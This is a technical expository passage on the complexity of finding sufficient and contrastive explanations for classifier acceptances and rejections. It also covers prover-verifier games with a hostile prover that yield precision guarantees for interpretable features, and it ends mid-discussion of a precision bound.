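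Cooper and Marques-Silva show that one pass is enough. If the decision needs a feature while many others are fixed, it still needs that feature when fewer are fixed, so the method tests each of the $n$ features exactly once. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021) note in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* that this greedy procedure was already well known in other fields. For example, programmers use it to shrink a contradictory set of constraints until removing any one of those left would resolve the contradiction.

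All the computational difficulty lies in the tests, which differ for acceptances and rejections. Fixing some features leaves a smaller classifier on the free features. The program must check whether this restricted classifier always accepts, if the original decision was an acceptance, or always rejects, if it was a rejection. These are the tautology test, which checks whether a logical formula is always true, and the unsatisfiability test, which checks whether it is never true.

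For the bank, a computer can try every combination of the free features. With 50 free features there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, so the computer needs a faster method. Complexity theorists ask whether a method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's written length. Below, a task is "easy" if a polynomial-time method for it exists. It is "hard" if such a method would prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ.

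### No method can avoid the test

Cooper and Marques-Silva prove that no algorithm can find reasons without running these tests. Their theorems concern families of classifiers that are closed under fixing features, which means that fixing some features of a classifier in the family gives another classifier in the family. Linear classifiers are one such family.

Finding a sufficient reason for an acceptance is easy for such a family if and only if the tautology test is easy for it (Theorem 5). The same equivalence holds between finding a sufficient reason for a rejection and testing unsatisfiability (Theorem 7).

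The greedy method proves one direction. For the other, suppose a fast program finds sufficient reasons for acceptances, and we want to know whether some classifier accepts every input. We pick any input and run the classifier on it. If the classifier rejects it, the answer is no. If the classifier accepts it, we use the program to find a sufficient reason. A classifier that accepts every input needs no facts to guarantee an acceptance, so the empty set is its only sufficient reason, and the program must return it. If the program returns anything else, the classifier rejects some input. The proof for rejections is the same, with acceptance and rejection swapped.

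The two theorems set separate conditions, so a family can meet one and fail the other. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) survey trees, rule sets and their ensembles and reach a similar conclusion, tracing many of their hardness results to the question of whether a model classifies every input the same way.

Hard tasks can still be feasible in practice. A single rejected input disproves the claim that a classifier always says yes, and running the classifier on that input confirms the rejection. Problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly in this way form the class co-NP. SAT solvers, programs that search for an input satisfying a formula, can often solve them. For any classifier that runs in polynomial time, $n$ calls to an ideal solver are enough to find a sufficient reason for either decision.

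### Accepting rules make rejections cheap to explain

Suppose a bank writes its policy as a list of accepting rules and rejects everyone else, so that its classifier is a DNF. Fixing some of the features guarantees rejection exactly when the fixed values violate at least one condition of every rule. Otherwise, setting the free features to the values required by an unviolated rule produces an accepted input. A program can check this in one pass over the rules, so sufficient reasons for default rejections are easy to find even though those rejections have no rule of their own.

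Acceptances are hard to explain because several rules can together cover all the values of the features that an explanation leaves free. Suppose the rules are "$x$ and $y$" and "$x$ and not $y$". An input with both features true satisfies the first rule, but $x$ alone guarantees acceptance because the second rule covers the case where $y$ is false. With many rules, checking whether they cover every combination of values is the tautology problem for DNFs, which is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in co-NP.

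Any rule that fires guarantees the acceptance, so a bank that does not mind giving an overlong reason can read one off immediately. Removing the superfluous conditions is hard, though. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient reason remains hard for a single rule set even if no rule has more than a fixed number of conditions.

Their definition of a rule set allows either answer as the default. If the bank instead lists the ways to be rejected and accepts everybody else, acceptances become easy to explain and rejections hard. In both cases, the default answer is easier to explain than the one the rules describe.

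### The lowest and the highest score

Many classifiers compute a score $h(x)$ and accept if it exceeds a threshold $t$. For these, the two tests become

$$\text{always yes} \iff \min_x h(x) > t, \qquad \text{always no} \iff \max_x h(x) \le t,$$

where $x$ ranges over the inputs that agree with the fixed values. Explaining acceptances therefore requires minimising the score, and explaining rejections requires maximising it. For some functions only one of these is easy.

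The main example in Cooper and Marques-Silva is the submodular function, which satisfies

$$h(\min(x,y)) + h(\max(x,y)) \le h(x) + h(y),$$

with the minimum and maximum taken feature by feature. The idea goes back to diminishing returns. In one version of their loan example, the higher salary counts in full and the lower one counts at most as much per unit, and that part of the score is submodular.

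A larger example shows why some explanations take more computation than others. A manager divides $n$ people into two teams, with $x_i = 1$ if person $i$ is in the first team. Let $h(x)$ be the number of pairs who do not get along and are on different teams. The classifier accepts a division if $h(x) > t$. For one pair who do not get along, the inputs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ score 1 each, while their minimum $(0,0)$ and maximum $(1,1)$ score 0, so the submodularity inequality holds. $h$ is the sum of these scores over all such pairs, and a sum of submodular functions is submodular, so $h$ is submodular too.

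A reason for an acceptance is a set of placements that guarantees more than $t$ separated pairs, wherever the other people go. If the people are drawn as points and the pairs as lines between them, testing such a reason means finding the fewest lines that a division with those placements can cut. This is the minimum-cut problem, which has fast algorithms. A reason for a rejection must guarantee at most $t$ separated pairs, wherever the other people go, so testing it means finding the largest possible cut with those placements. The maximum-cut problem is NP-hard, and Theorem 7 shows that finding a reason for a rejection is NP-hard too.

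For supermodular functions, the inequality is reversed, and so is the difference in difficulty. If the score counted friends placed on the same team, rejections would be easy to explain and acceptances would be hard.

Linear scores make both acceptances and rejections easy to explain because each feature contributes separately. Setting every free feature to 0 gives the lowest possible score when the weights are positive, and setting them all to 1 gives the highest. For example, suppose a classifier accepts when $h(x) = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ is above 5. For the all-true input, trying to drop features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the reason $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$, which guarantees a score of at least 6. The reverse order gives $\{x_1, x_2\}$, which guarantees at least 7. No feature can be removed from either reason, but the second is shorter. With a linear score, trying to drop the features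 that matter least first always gives a shortest reason.

For monotone classifiers, both acceptances and rejections are easy to explain, even if the score is complicated. The score is lowest when all the free features have their lowest values, and highest when they all have their highest. Each test therefore takes a single run of the classifier and requires no access to its internals. This applies to both the bank's rule and monotone neural networks.

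Combining several easy scores can again make one kind of decision harder to explain than the other. Suppose a lender requires applicants to pass $r$ linear cut-offs at once. To confirm that the restricted classifier always accepts, a program minimises each score separately and compares it with its own threshold. Rejections cannot be checked one cut-off at a time, because each cut-off may be passable on its own even when no applicant can pass them all. With yes-or-no features, deciding whether any applicant can pass them all is an integer programming problem, which is NP-hard. Acceptances are therefore easy to explain and rejections hard, although both would be easy with any single cut-off.

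### Constraints can spoil one side

If some inputs are impossible, the program must minimise or maximise over only the possible ones. For features with finitely many values, Cooper and Marques-Silva describe the constraints that keep this easy. A set of possible inputs is min-closed if the feature-by-feature minimum of any two possible inputs is also possible, and max-closed if the same holds for the maximum. A score is antitone, the reverse of monotone, if raising a feature never raises the score.

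| Score | Acceptances are easy if the constraints are | Rejections are easy if the constraints are |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | min-closed | max-closed |
| Antitone | max-closed | min-closed |
| Submodular | both | hard even without constraints |
| Supermodular | hard even without constraints | both |

The first row follows from the argument about lowest and highest values. If the constraints are min-closed, the possible inputs that match the fixed values include a single lowest one, where a monotone score is smallest. Otherwise, there may be many inputs that can't be lowered further, and the program may have to compare them all. Rejections likewise need a single highest input.

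With the features "male" and "pregnant", the constraint "no man is pregnant" is min-closed. A man and a pregnant woman are both possible, and so is their minimum, a woman who is not pregnant, but their maximum, a pregnant man, is not. Under constraints of this form, a monotone classifier's acceptances remain easy to explain, but its rejections can become hard. Suppose that an employer accepts candidates who have held more than $t$ of $n$ posts, and that certain pairs of posts exclude each other. A program can test a reason for an acceptance by counting the posts it names. To test a reason for a rejection, it must find the largest number of compatible posts that a candidate who fits the reason could have held, which is the NP-hard independent-set problem.

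Gorji and Rubin's university example has the opposite kind of constraint, that every student takes probability or logic. A student who takes only probability and one who takes only logic are both possible, but their minimum, a student who takes neither, is not. The constraint is max-closed, so rejections stay easy to explain for a monotone score. The rule that nobody has worked for more years than they have lived is both min-closed and max-closed, so acceptances and rejections both stay easy to explain.

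Cooper and Marques-Silva's Theorem 20 shows that, for each family of score-based classifiers it covers, finding a sufficient reason for an acceptance is either possible in polynomial time or NP-hard, and the same is true for a rejection. The theorem covers many families, each with scores that are sums of non-negative functions that depend on a few features and come from a fixed finite set. This set must be closed under fixing features, and any constraints must also come from a fixed finite set. Such a dichotomy is not guaranteed in general, because if P and NP differ, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete.

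The proof relies on a known dichotomy for minimising sums of this kind. To cover rejections, Cooper and Marques-Silva subtract each part of the score from a common upper bound, which turns maximising the old score into minimising a new one, and then apply the dichotomy to the new set of functions. Because the two sets of functions differ, explaining one kind of decision can be easy while explaining the other is hard. Both can also be hard, for example when the manager's score adds points for some pairs being together and for others being apart.

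### Contrastive explanations cost the same as sufficient reasons

For any set of features, either their values fix the decision or some change to the other features can flip it. Finding a contrastive explanation for an acceptance therefore involves testing whether a restricted classifier ever rejects. This is the tautology test with its answer reversed, so the same program can do both. As a result, contrastive explanations for acceptances are easy to find exactly when sufficient reasons for acceptances are, and likewise for rejections (Cooper and Marques-Silva, Theorem 15).

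This removes the difference in computational difficulty between the two kinds of explanation, but not between acceptances and rejections. If a bank accepts applicants by rules and rejects the rest by default, a program can easily find a change that would get a rejected applicant accepted, because the change only has to make one rule true. Finding a smallest change that would get an accepted applicant rejected is hard, because the change has to make every rule false.

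The list of sufficient reasons and the list of contrastive explanations also determine each other. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) restates the known result that each sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. The couple who meet every condition have the contrastive explanations $\{s_1, s_2\}$ and $\{a_1, a_2\}$. Picking one feature from each gives their four sufficient reasons.

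Contrastive explanations and sufficient reasons are equally hard to find if they only need to contain nothing superfluous, but not if they must have the fewest features possible. Ordyniak and colleagues report that a program can find a shortest contrastive explanation for a decision tree in polynomial time, whereas finding a shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard. To find the contrastive explanation, the program can count the features the input would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite answer, then choose the leaf with the fewest. Counting leaf by leaf doesn't work for a sufficient reason, because it has to rule out all the opposite leaves together.

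A contrastive explanation also guarantees less than a rejected applicant may want. The older couple could get the loan if the first partner were younger, but only if enough of their other facts stay the same. To get a stronger guarantee, Ignatiev and colleagues take the changed input that flips the decision, here the same couple with a young first partner, and find a sufficient reason for the decision on it. One such reason is that the first partner is young enough and earns enough. The bank can then tell the couple that it would accept them if the first partner were young enough and kept the same salary, whatever the second partner's salary and age.

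The changed features always belong to the new sufficient reason. If one of them did not, the applicant could change it back and keep the new decision, so the contrastive explanation would have included an unnecessary change. This two-step method uses both tests because it first explains a rejection and then an acceptance. With accepting rules, the first step is easy and the second is hard, unless the applicant settles for a guarantee that may include unnecessary facts.

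### Without an input, both sides cost the same

A customer may ask why people get refused loans in general. One answer is what Cooper and Marques-Silva call an absolute explanation, which is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees rejection, chosen without reference to a particular applicant. They prove that, for features with finitely many values, finding an absolute explanation for acceptances is easy if and only if the tautology and unsatisfiability tests are both easy (Theorem 25). The same condition applies to rejections (Corollary 26).

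To explain acceptances in general, the program first builds an accepted input by fixing the features one at a time, using the unsatisfiability test to check that an acceptance is still possible. Then it uses the tautology test to shrink this input to a sufficient reason. To explain rejections, it swaps the roles of the tests, using the tautology test to find a rejected input and the unsatisfiability test to shrink it. Since both tasks need both tests, either both are easy or both are hard.

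This equality makes explanations harder to find for some classifiers. If a classifier accepts applicants who match one of its rules and rejects everyone else by default, it is easy to explain why a given applicant was rejected, but hard to find a reason for rejection without starting from an applicant. Finding such a reason requires determining whether any possible applicant would be rejected, which is already known when there is a rejected applicant to explain.

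### Necessary and sufficient conditions for a class

Other work finds an inequality that is easy to confuse with the one between acceptances and rejections. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) studies conditions that every input in a class meets. For instance, if everybody who gets a loan is male, then being male is necessary for acceptance. Their 2026 companion paper, *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, covers conditions that guarantee membership of the class. In both papers, a condition is a list of requirements that must all hold, and each requirement either gives a feature a value or states that two features are equal or different. For example, a sufficient condition for a loan could be that the applicant has a stable job and that "has debts" and "has a good credit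 history" have the same value.

The inequality is largest for binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a flowchart that tests one feature at each node and ends in a leaf labelled 1 or 0. Unlike in a decision tree, branches can merge again. The bank's diagram could first test $s_1$ and, if the answer is no, $s_2$. A yes to either leads to the same test of $a_1$, followed if necessary by a test of $a_2$. In the diagrams that Calautti and colleagues consider, no path tests the same feature twice.

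Checking that a condition is necessary is NL-complete for these diagrams. NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic program can solve with very little memory, and all of them are solvable in polynomial time. Checking that a condition is sufficient is co-NP-complete.

The difference comes from the counterexample needed to prove a condition wrong. A condition is not necessary for acceptance if some accepted input breaks at least one of its requirements. Each requirement mentions at most two features, so a program can look for such an input by following a path to a leaf labelled 1 and keeping track of only those two. A condition is not sufficient for acceptance if some rejected input meets all its requirements. If many of them tie features together, the program has to store many earlier answers as it follows the path.

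The hardness proof starts from a logical formula in which variables may occur many times, and replaces every occurrence with a new feature. No feature occurs twice, so a small diagram can represent the new formula. The condition requires all copies of each original variable to be equal. It is sufficient for rejection exactly when no assignment satisfies the original formula, and deciding that is co-NP-complete. Without requirements that compare features, checking a sufficient condition on such a diagram is easy, because a program can fix the stated values and check which leaves are still reachable. The hardness result is therefore compatible with sufficient reasons for single decisions being easy to compute.

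In a two-class problem, a condition is sufficient for acceptance exactly when its negation is necessary for rejection. This does not show that checking sufficiency and checking necessity are equally hard, because the negation may not be an allowed condition. Negating several requirements joined by "and" gives their negations joined by "or", which the language of conditions does not include.

The gap widens for the most informative conditions. A necessary condition is most informative if it lets through as few inputs as possible, and checking this is still NL-complete. If a necessary condition can be tightened, adding a single requirement is enough, and there are only about $n^2$ requirements to try. A sufficient condition is most informative if no other sufficient condition covers all the same inputs and more. Checking this may require considering entirely different conditions, and it is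 complete for $\Pi_2^P$, a class that contains co-NP and that researchers believe is larger.

Both results cover acceptances and rejections alike, because the class is part of the question, so they don't show that rejections are harder to explain. Swapping the labels on the diagram's leaves turns a question about acceptances into one about rejections. The resulting diagram represents the complement and has the same size and shape.

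### Which classifiers allow a cheap swap

Decision trees allow the same swap as diagrams. So do decision lists, in which the first matching rule decides, because the answer in every rule, including the default, can be reversed. For a neural network with a single output, the swap means reversing the signs of the last layer's weights and adjusting for ties. In all these families, acceptances and rejections are therefore equally hard to explain. Huang and colleagues call a classifier congruent if finding out whether it ever gives one answer is as hard as finding out whether it ever gives the other.

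Congruence does not guarantee that explanation is easy. For decision trees, both tests are easy because a program can remove the branches that the fixed values rule out and compare the labels on the remaining leaves. For decision lists and neural networks, both tests are hard. A DNF is a special case of a decision list, so acceptances are hard to explain for lists in general, and swapping the accept and reject labels shows that rejections are hard to explain too.

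No efficient method can swap the answers of every DNF if the result must also be a DNF. For example, the rule that accepts a couple if at least one of ten requirements is met by both partners is a DNF with ten terms, but its complement needs 1,024. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) shows that, unless P equals NP, there is also no efficient swap for DNNFs, a more general kind of circuit in which the parts joined by an "and" never share a feature. It is easy to test whether a DNNF is satisfiable, because an "and" can be true exactly when each of its parts can be. With an efficient swap, one could take any formula made of "or" clauses joined by "and", write its complement as a DNF, which is a kind of DNNF, and swap the answers to get a DNNF for the original formula. The easy test would then show whether that formula is satisfiable, so P would equal NP.

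Adding a second property makes the tautology test easy too. In a d-DNNF, the parts joined by an "or" can never be true at the same time, so a program can count the accepted inputs by multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or", with an adjustment for features that a part does not mention. The classifier always answers yes exactly when the count is $2^n$. Huang and colleagues use these tests to find sufficient reasons for both decisions in polynomial time. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) builds a query language for explanations on the same two tests. When both are easy, a program can answer any fixed yes-or-no query in the language with a fixed number of calls to a solver for NP problems.

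Both tests can be easy even when no polynomial-time algorithm can swap a circuit's acceptances and rejections while keeping its type. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (Vinall-Smeeth, 2024) proves this for structured d-DNNFs, which are d-DNNFs whose parts follow a common ordering scheme. The complement of such a circuit can be too large to write down as another structured d-DNNF in polynomial time, but a program can still explain both acceptances and rejections from the original.

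| Classifier | Cheap swap within the family | Reasons for acceptances | Reasons for rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, binary decision diagram | yes | easy | easy |
| Structured d-DNNF | no | easy | easy |
| Decision list, neural network | yes | hard | hard |
| DNF, DNNF | no | hard | easy |

A bank in the last row can make both acceptances and rejections easy to explain by keeping a separate description of its rejections. Huang and colleagues prove that if one DNNF describes the acceptances and another the rejections, and every input satisfies exactly one of them, then sufficient reasons for both decisions are easy to find. To test whether some facts guarantee a loan, a program checks that they leave no way to satisfy the DNNF for rejections. In the small loan example, the second partner's salary rules out rejection under the rule for couples who both earn too little, and their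 age rules out rejection under the rule for couples who are both too old. No rejection rule is left, so these two facts guarantee acceptance.

The second description can be exponentially longer than the first, as the 1,024 terms show. The bank also has to check that the two descriptions leave no gaps and never overlap. Huang and colleagues place that check in co-NP, but the bank has to do it only once, when it adopts the policy.

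## What proofs about provers and verifiers guarantee for each class

Checking a reason for a neural network's decision against every possible input is hard, whether the network accepts or rejects. Some researchers instead count how often a hostile prover misleads a verifier that decides from a few features of each input. They then use a theorem to derive a guarantee about the features from these counts.

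In this work the two classes are usually facts about the inputs, such as whether a photograph shows a boat, and the verifier tries to determine the class from partial evidence. The classes can also be an existing classifier's decisions. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* that an auditor of a hiring system could take the system's past decisions as the true classes. For a bank, the two classes would then be acceptance and rejection.

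### The game for one class

Suppose the bank clerk's only task is to confirm that couples qualify for a loan, and the clerk sees only the papers handed in. A helpful prover gets the files of couples who qualify and picks papers to show the clerk. A hostile prover gets the files of couples who do not qualify and tries to pick papers the clerk will accept. Neither prover can forge anything, and the clerk does not know which one picked the papers. The clerk either accepts the papers as evidence that the couple qualifies or refuses them.

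Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, defines two measures for this game. Let $D_1$ be the inputs in the class and $D_{-1}$ the inputs outside it. Let $M(x)$ be the evidence that the helpful prover picks from input $x$, and let $A(z) = 1$ if the verifier accepts evidence $z$. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|\{x \in D_1 : A(M(x)) = 1\}|}{|D_1|}, \qquad \text{soundness} = \frac{|\{x \in D_{-1} : \text{no } z \text{ in } x \text{ has } A(z) = 1\}|}{|D_{-1}|}.$$

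A clerk who asks for one good salary and one young enough partner has completeness 1 and soundness 1, because those two facts are a sufficient reason for acceptance. A clerk who asks only for one good salary also has completeness 1, since every qualifying couple has one. But three of the seven combinations of facts that the bank rejects include a good salary, so this clerk's soundness is only 4/7.

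Completeness depends only on inputs in the class, and soundness only on inputs outside it. Neither measures whether anyone could prove that an input is outside the class.

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, study a game with the same bias towards one answer. Its single prover always argues for "yes", which helps the verifier when the right answer is yes and works against it when the right answer is no. They want a verifier that at least one prover can convince of every correct yes and that no prover can convince of a false one.

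Whether training tends towards such a verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information. If the verifier already knows the input when it chooses its strategy, it can settle on the right answer and ignore the evidence. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first and sees the input later, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly the complete and sound ones. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that this result depends on restrictive assumptions about the players' strategies. Without them, some problems have a good verifier, but a stable outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one.

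### Why the game needs a hostile prover

Without a hostile prover, a one-class verifier can accept everything and reach completeness 1. A verifier that must choose between two classes cannot do this, but it can collude with the helpful prover.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the prover shows the verifier a single comma from every text in one class and a single full stop from every text in the other. The verifier can then name the class almost perfectly, although most texts contain both marks and neither mark is related to the class. High accuracy therefore does not show that the evidence is informative.

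A hostile prover can defeat this strategy by showing a comma from a text for which the helpful prover would show a full stop. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain sea and sky. At first the helpful prover shows sea for boats and sky for islands, and the verifier learns this code. The hostile prover then shows the sky from a boat picture, and the verifier answers "island". To avoid such errors, the verifier starts answering "don't know" to both sea and sky. The helpful prover can no longer get a right answer with either, so it has to show the boat or the island itself.

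### Short proofs of one answer and of both

The one-class game resembles the definition of NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly. For example, a single accepted input proves that a classifier accepts at least one input, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a classifier rejects every input.

A verifier that can confirm both classes corresponds to a problem in both NP and co-NP, where yes and no answers both have short proofs. Suppose a manager asks whether a group can be split into two teams so that nobody shares a team with a person they dislike. Two such teams prove that the answer is yes. To prove that it is no, it is enough to point to an odd number of people who could stand in a circle with each disliking the next. Their teams would have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible with an odd number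 of people.

Hammond and Adam-Day match the game of Anil and colleagues to NP and the classifiers of Wäldchen and colleagues to MA, a relative of NP in which the verifier may use random choices and make occasional errors. MA stands for Merlin and Arthur, the traditional names of the helpful prover and the verifier. Wäldchen and colleagues call the hostile prover Morgana. But the definition behind this comparison requires completeness only for a set of "yes" inputs and soundness only outside it. A verifier for both the "yes" and "no" classes must meet this requirement for the set and for its complement, so its problem must also have short proofs of this kind for "no".

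The complexity classes also set a stricter requirement on the verifier for each input than the measures for trained verifiers do. In an interactive proof, the verifier must answer correctly with high probability on every input, whereas a trained verifier with 98% soundness may fail every time on the same 2% of inputs.

If all combinations of feature values can occur, perfect evidence for both classes limits how much a prover can help. Evidence that never misleads contains a sufficient reason. If $k$ features are always enough for either class, the bound $D \le C_0 \cdot C_1$ implies that a verifier could determine the class without a prover by checking at most $k^2$ features. When some inputs are impossible, a prover can reduce the number of features a verifier must check by far more. In the example of a ball in one of $2n$ boxes, a prover who knows where the ball is can prove either answer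 by opening one box, while a verifier alone may have to open $n$.

### Six players or three

Chang and colleagues cover both classes by running the one-class game twice. For class 0, a helpful prover picks words from texts in class 0, a hostile prover picks words from texts in class 1, and a verifier estimates which prover picked the words. Three more players do the same for class 1, with the classes swapped. Each new text then gets two selections of words, one in favour of each class.

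They analyse a simplified version in which a text is an unordered collection of words, words occur independently of one another within each class, and the provers pick each word independently. Let $p_i$ be the share of class-0 texts from which the helpful prover shows word $i$, and $q_i$ the share of class-1 texts that contain it. The best hostile prover shows word $i$ in a share

$$\min(p_i, q_i)$$

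of class-1 texts. It copies the helpful prover wherever it can, but it can't show words that aren't there. Suppose 95% of the texts in both classes contain a comma. If the helpful prover shows a comma from 90% of class-0 texts, the hostile prover can do the same in class 1, and the comma tells the verifier nothing. If "excellent" occurs in 20% of class-0 texts and 2% of class-1 texts, the hostile prover can copy it in only 2%. The best helpful prover therefore chooses from words that are more common in its own class.

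The same theorem holds for class 1 with the labels exchanged. The mutual information between the chosen words and the class, a standard measure of how much the words reveal about the class, is the sum of one term for each class. Each half of the game increases a generalised version of its own term. But the theorem covers only perfect play, so it doesn't guarantee how good the words are if the verifier still makes errors in, say, 3% of cases. Wäldchen and colleagues add that words and pixels are rarely independent, and that the importance of a feature often depends on the features around it.

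Their own design uses the same three players for both classes. The verifier $A$ looks at the evidence and answers 1, −1, or 0 to abstain. The helpful prover $M$ tries to get the right class from $A$, and the hostile prover $\widehat M$ tries to get the wrong one.

Two separate one-class verifiers may both accept, which is a contradiction, or both refuse, which amounts to "don't know". A single verifier can't name both classes for the same evidence. This design uses the fact that every input has exactly one class. Wäldchen and colleagues also expect a shared network to learn better, because simple patterns such as edges and corners help it recognise both classes.

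In the one-class game, a refusal means only that the class was not shown. With three answers, a rejection can have its own evidence, since the verifier can return −1 because some feature supports −1. It can return 0 if nothing it has seen supports either class.

### The worse class determines both measures

Let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution from which inputs come, and let $\mathcal D_l$ be the same distribution restricted to class $l$. Wäldchen and colleagues define a completeness error $\epsilon_c$ and a soundness error $\epsilon_s$ by

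$$\min_{l \in \{-1,1\}} \mathbb P_{x \sim \mathcal D_l}\big[A(M(x)) = l\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon_c, \qquad \max_{l \in \{-1,1\}} \mathbb P_{x \sim \mathcal D_l}\big[A(\widehat M(x)) = -l\big] \le \epsilon_s.$$

An abstention counts as a failure if the evidence came from the helpful prover, but not if it came from the hostile one. A verifier that always abstains is therefore perfectly sound and has completeness 0.

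The minimum and maximum matter because one class can be much easier to prove than the other. In the example of the bank with ten requirements, each of which either partner can meet, suppose the provers can show only two facts. Two facts are enough to prove a rejection, but an acceptance takes ten, so a verifier that never makes an error has to abstain on every couple the bank accepts. If each fact is true half the time, independently of the others, the bank accepts only $(3/4)^{10}$ of couples, or about 5.6%. The verifier then gives the right answer for 94.4% of all couples, but its completeness over the worse class is 0 because it never confirms an acceptance.

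A rare class is also harder to measure. Wäldchen and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for a limited number of test inputs. Applied to a class with $N$ test inputs, it adds a margin of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\ln\tfrac{4}{\eta}}$$

to each measured error, where $\eta$ is the accepted risk that the margin is too small. With $\eta = 0.05$, a class with 9,500 test inputs needs a margin of about 1.5 percentage points. A class with 500 needs 6.6.

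### A guarantee against a perfect hostile prover

Completeness and soundness describe the verifier's answers. The theorems connect them to the precision of the features, which is the share of inputs containing a feature that belong to the class it supports. The average precision of a prover is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(M) = \mathbb E_{y \sim \mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb P_{x \sim \mathcal D}\big[c(x) = c(y) \,\big|\, M(y) \subseteq x\big]\Big],$$

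where $c(x)$ is the class of $x$ and $M(y) \subseteq x$ means that $x$ contains the feature that the prover picked from $y$. To compute it, one draws an input $y$, takes the feature shown for it, finds all inputs with that feature, and records what share of them are in the same class as $y$. The result is the average over all $y$.

A feature with precision 1 is close to a sufficient reason. Every input that has the feature and comes from the distribution $\mathcal D$ belongs to the same class, although the feature may include superfluous parts. The guarantee does not extend to other inputs. If every boat photograph in a collection shows water and no other photograph does, water has precision 1 as evidence for boats in that collection, even though photographs elsewhere can show water without a boat.

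Theorem 2.7 of Wäldchen and colleagues fixes a helpful prover $M$ and pairs it with the best possible verifier, which then faces the best possible hostile prover. Let

$$\epsilon_M = \min_A \max_{\widehat M}\ \mathbb P_{x \sim \mathcal D}\big[A(M(x)) \ne c(x) \ \text{ or } \ A(\widehat M(x)) = -c(x)\big]$$

be the share of inputs on which the helpful prover fails or the hostile one succeeds. The theorem guarantees a set $D'$ that contains at least a share $1 - \epsilon_M$ of all inputs and on which the helpful prover's features have precision 1.

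The proof removes every input on which the best verifier fails. Suppose two remaining inputs $x$ and $y$ belonged to different classes and $x$ contained the feature $M(y)$. The verifier answers with the class of $y$ when shown $M(y)$, so the hostile prover could show it that feature from $x$ and get a wrong answer. But then $x$ would already have been removed, so no such pair remains.

The guarantee applies equally to both classes, but it doesn't protect a small one, because $\epsilon_M$ is a share of all inputs. For the bank with ten requirements and evidence of two facts, $\epsilon_M$ is at most 5.6%, and $D'$ could be exactly the set of rejected couples. Every feature then has precision 1 on $D'$, but only because $D'$ contains a single class.

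### Fish and fruit

Few errors do not imply high precision on the whole dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with a counterexample of 14 invented images.

Class −1 has six images, each with a different fish, and a seventh with six different fruits. Class 1 has six images, each with a different one of those fruits, and a seventh with all six fish. The helpful prover shows a fish for class −1 and a fruit for class 1 whenever it can, and the verifier answers −1 when it sees a fish and 1 when it sees a fruit.

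This works for the 12 images with a single object. It fails for the image with six fish and for the image with six fruits, which belongs to class −1 but contains only evidence for class 1. One image in seven fails in each class, so $\epsilon_c = \epsilon_s = 1/7$.

Yet no feature is informative, because each fish and each fruit appears in exactly one image of each class. Somebody who sees only the fish has to guess the class, so the average precision is 1/2. Theorem 2.7 still holds, with $\epsilon_M = 1/7$ and the 12 single-object images as $D'$. Without the two crowded images, each fish occurs only in class −1.

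The verifier does well because "some fish" is good evidence for class −1, even though no particular fish is. Six of the seven images in class −1 contain a fish, against one of the seven in class 1. Asymmetric feature correlation measures how far the quality of the set can exceed the quality of its members. For a set $F$ of features, let $F^*$ be the inputs that contain at least one of them. For class $l$ and a feature $z$ in $F$, let

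$$\kappa_l(z, F) = \frac{\mathbb P_{x \sim \mathcal D_{-l}}[z \subseteq x \mid x \in F^*]}{\mathbb P_{x \sim \mathcal D_l}[z \subseteq x \mid x \in F^*]}.$$

If $F$ is the set of all fish and $l = -1$, the numerator is 1, because the only image in class 1 with any fish has every fish. The denominator is 1/6, because each fish appears in one of the six fish images in class −1, so the ratio is 6.

The correlation $\kappa$ of the whole dataset is the largest value that any set of features gives for either class:

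$$\kappa = \max_{l}\ \max_{F}\ \mathbb E_{y \sim \mathcal D_l|_{F^*}}\Big[\max_{z \in F,\ z \subseteq y} \kappa_l(z, F)\Big].$$

The expectation is over inputs $y$ in class $l$ that contain a feature from $F$. For each such input, the inner maximum takes the feature with the highest ratio. For fish and fruit, $\kappa = 6$.

### The guarantee for imperfect players

Theorem 2.11 covers the whole dataset and lets all three players make mistakes:

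$$\text{average precision of } M \ \ge\ 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{u}{1 - \epsilon_c + u/B}, \qquad u = \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s}{\alpha}.$$

$\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_s$ are the errors over the worse class, and $\kappa$ is the asymmetric feature correlation. The imbalance $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The relative success rate $\alpha$ compares the hostile prover's skill with the helpful prover's, and is 1 if both always find convincing evidence when it exists.

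For fish and fruit, $B = \alpha = 1$, and the guaranteed precision is

$$1 - \frac17 - \frac{6 \cdot \frac17}{\frac67 + 6 \cdot \frac17} = \frac67 - \frac12 = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36.$$

The true precision is 1/2, so the guarantee holds but is somewhat low. With more kinds of fish and fruit, both errors shrink and the guarantee approaches the true precision. The last column below shows what the formula would give if we ignored the correlation and set $\kappa = 1$.

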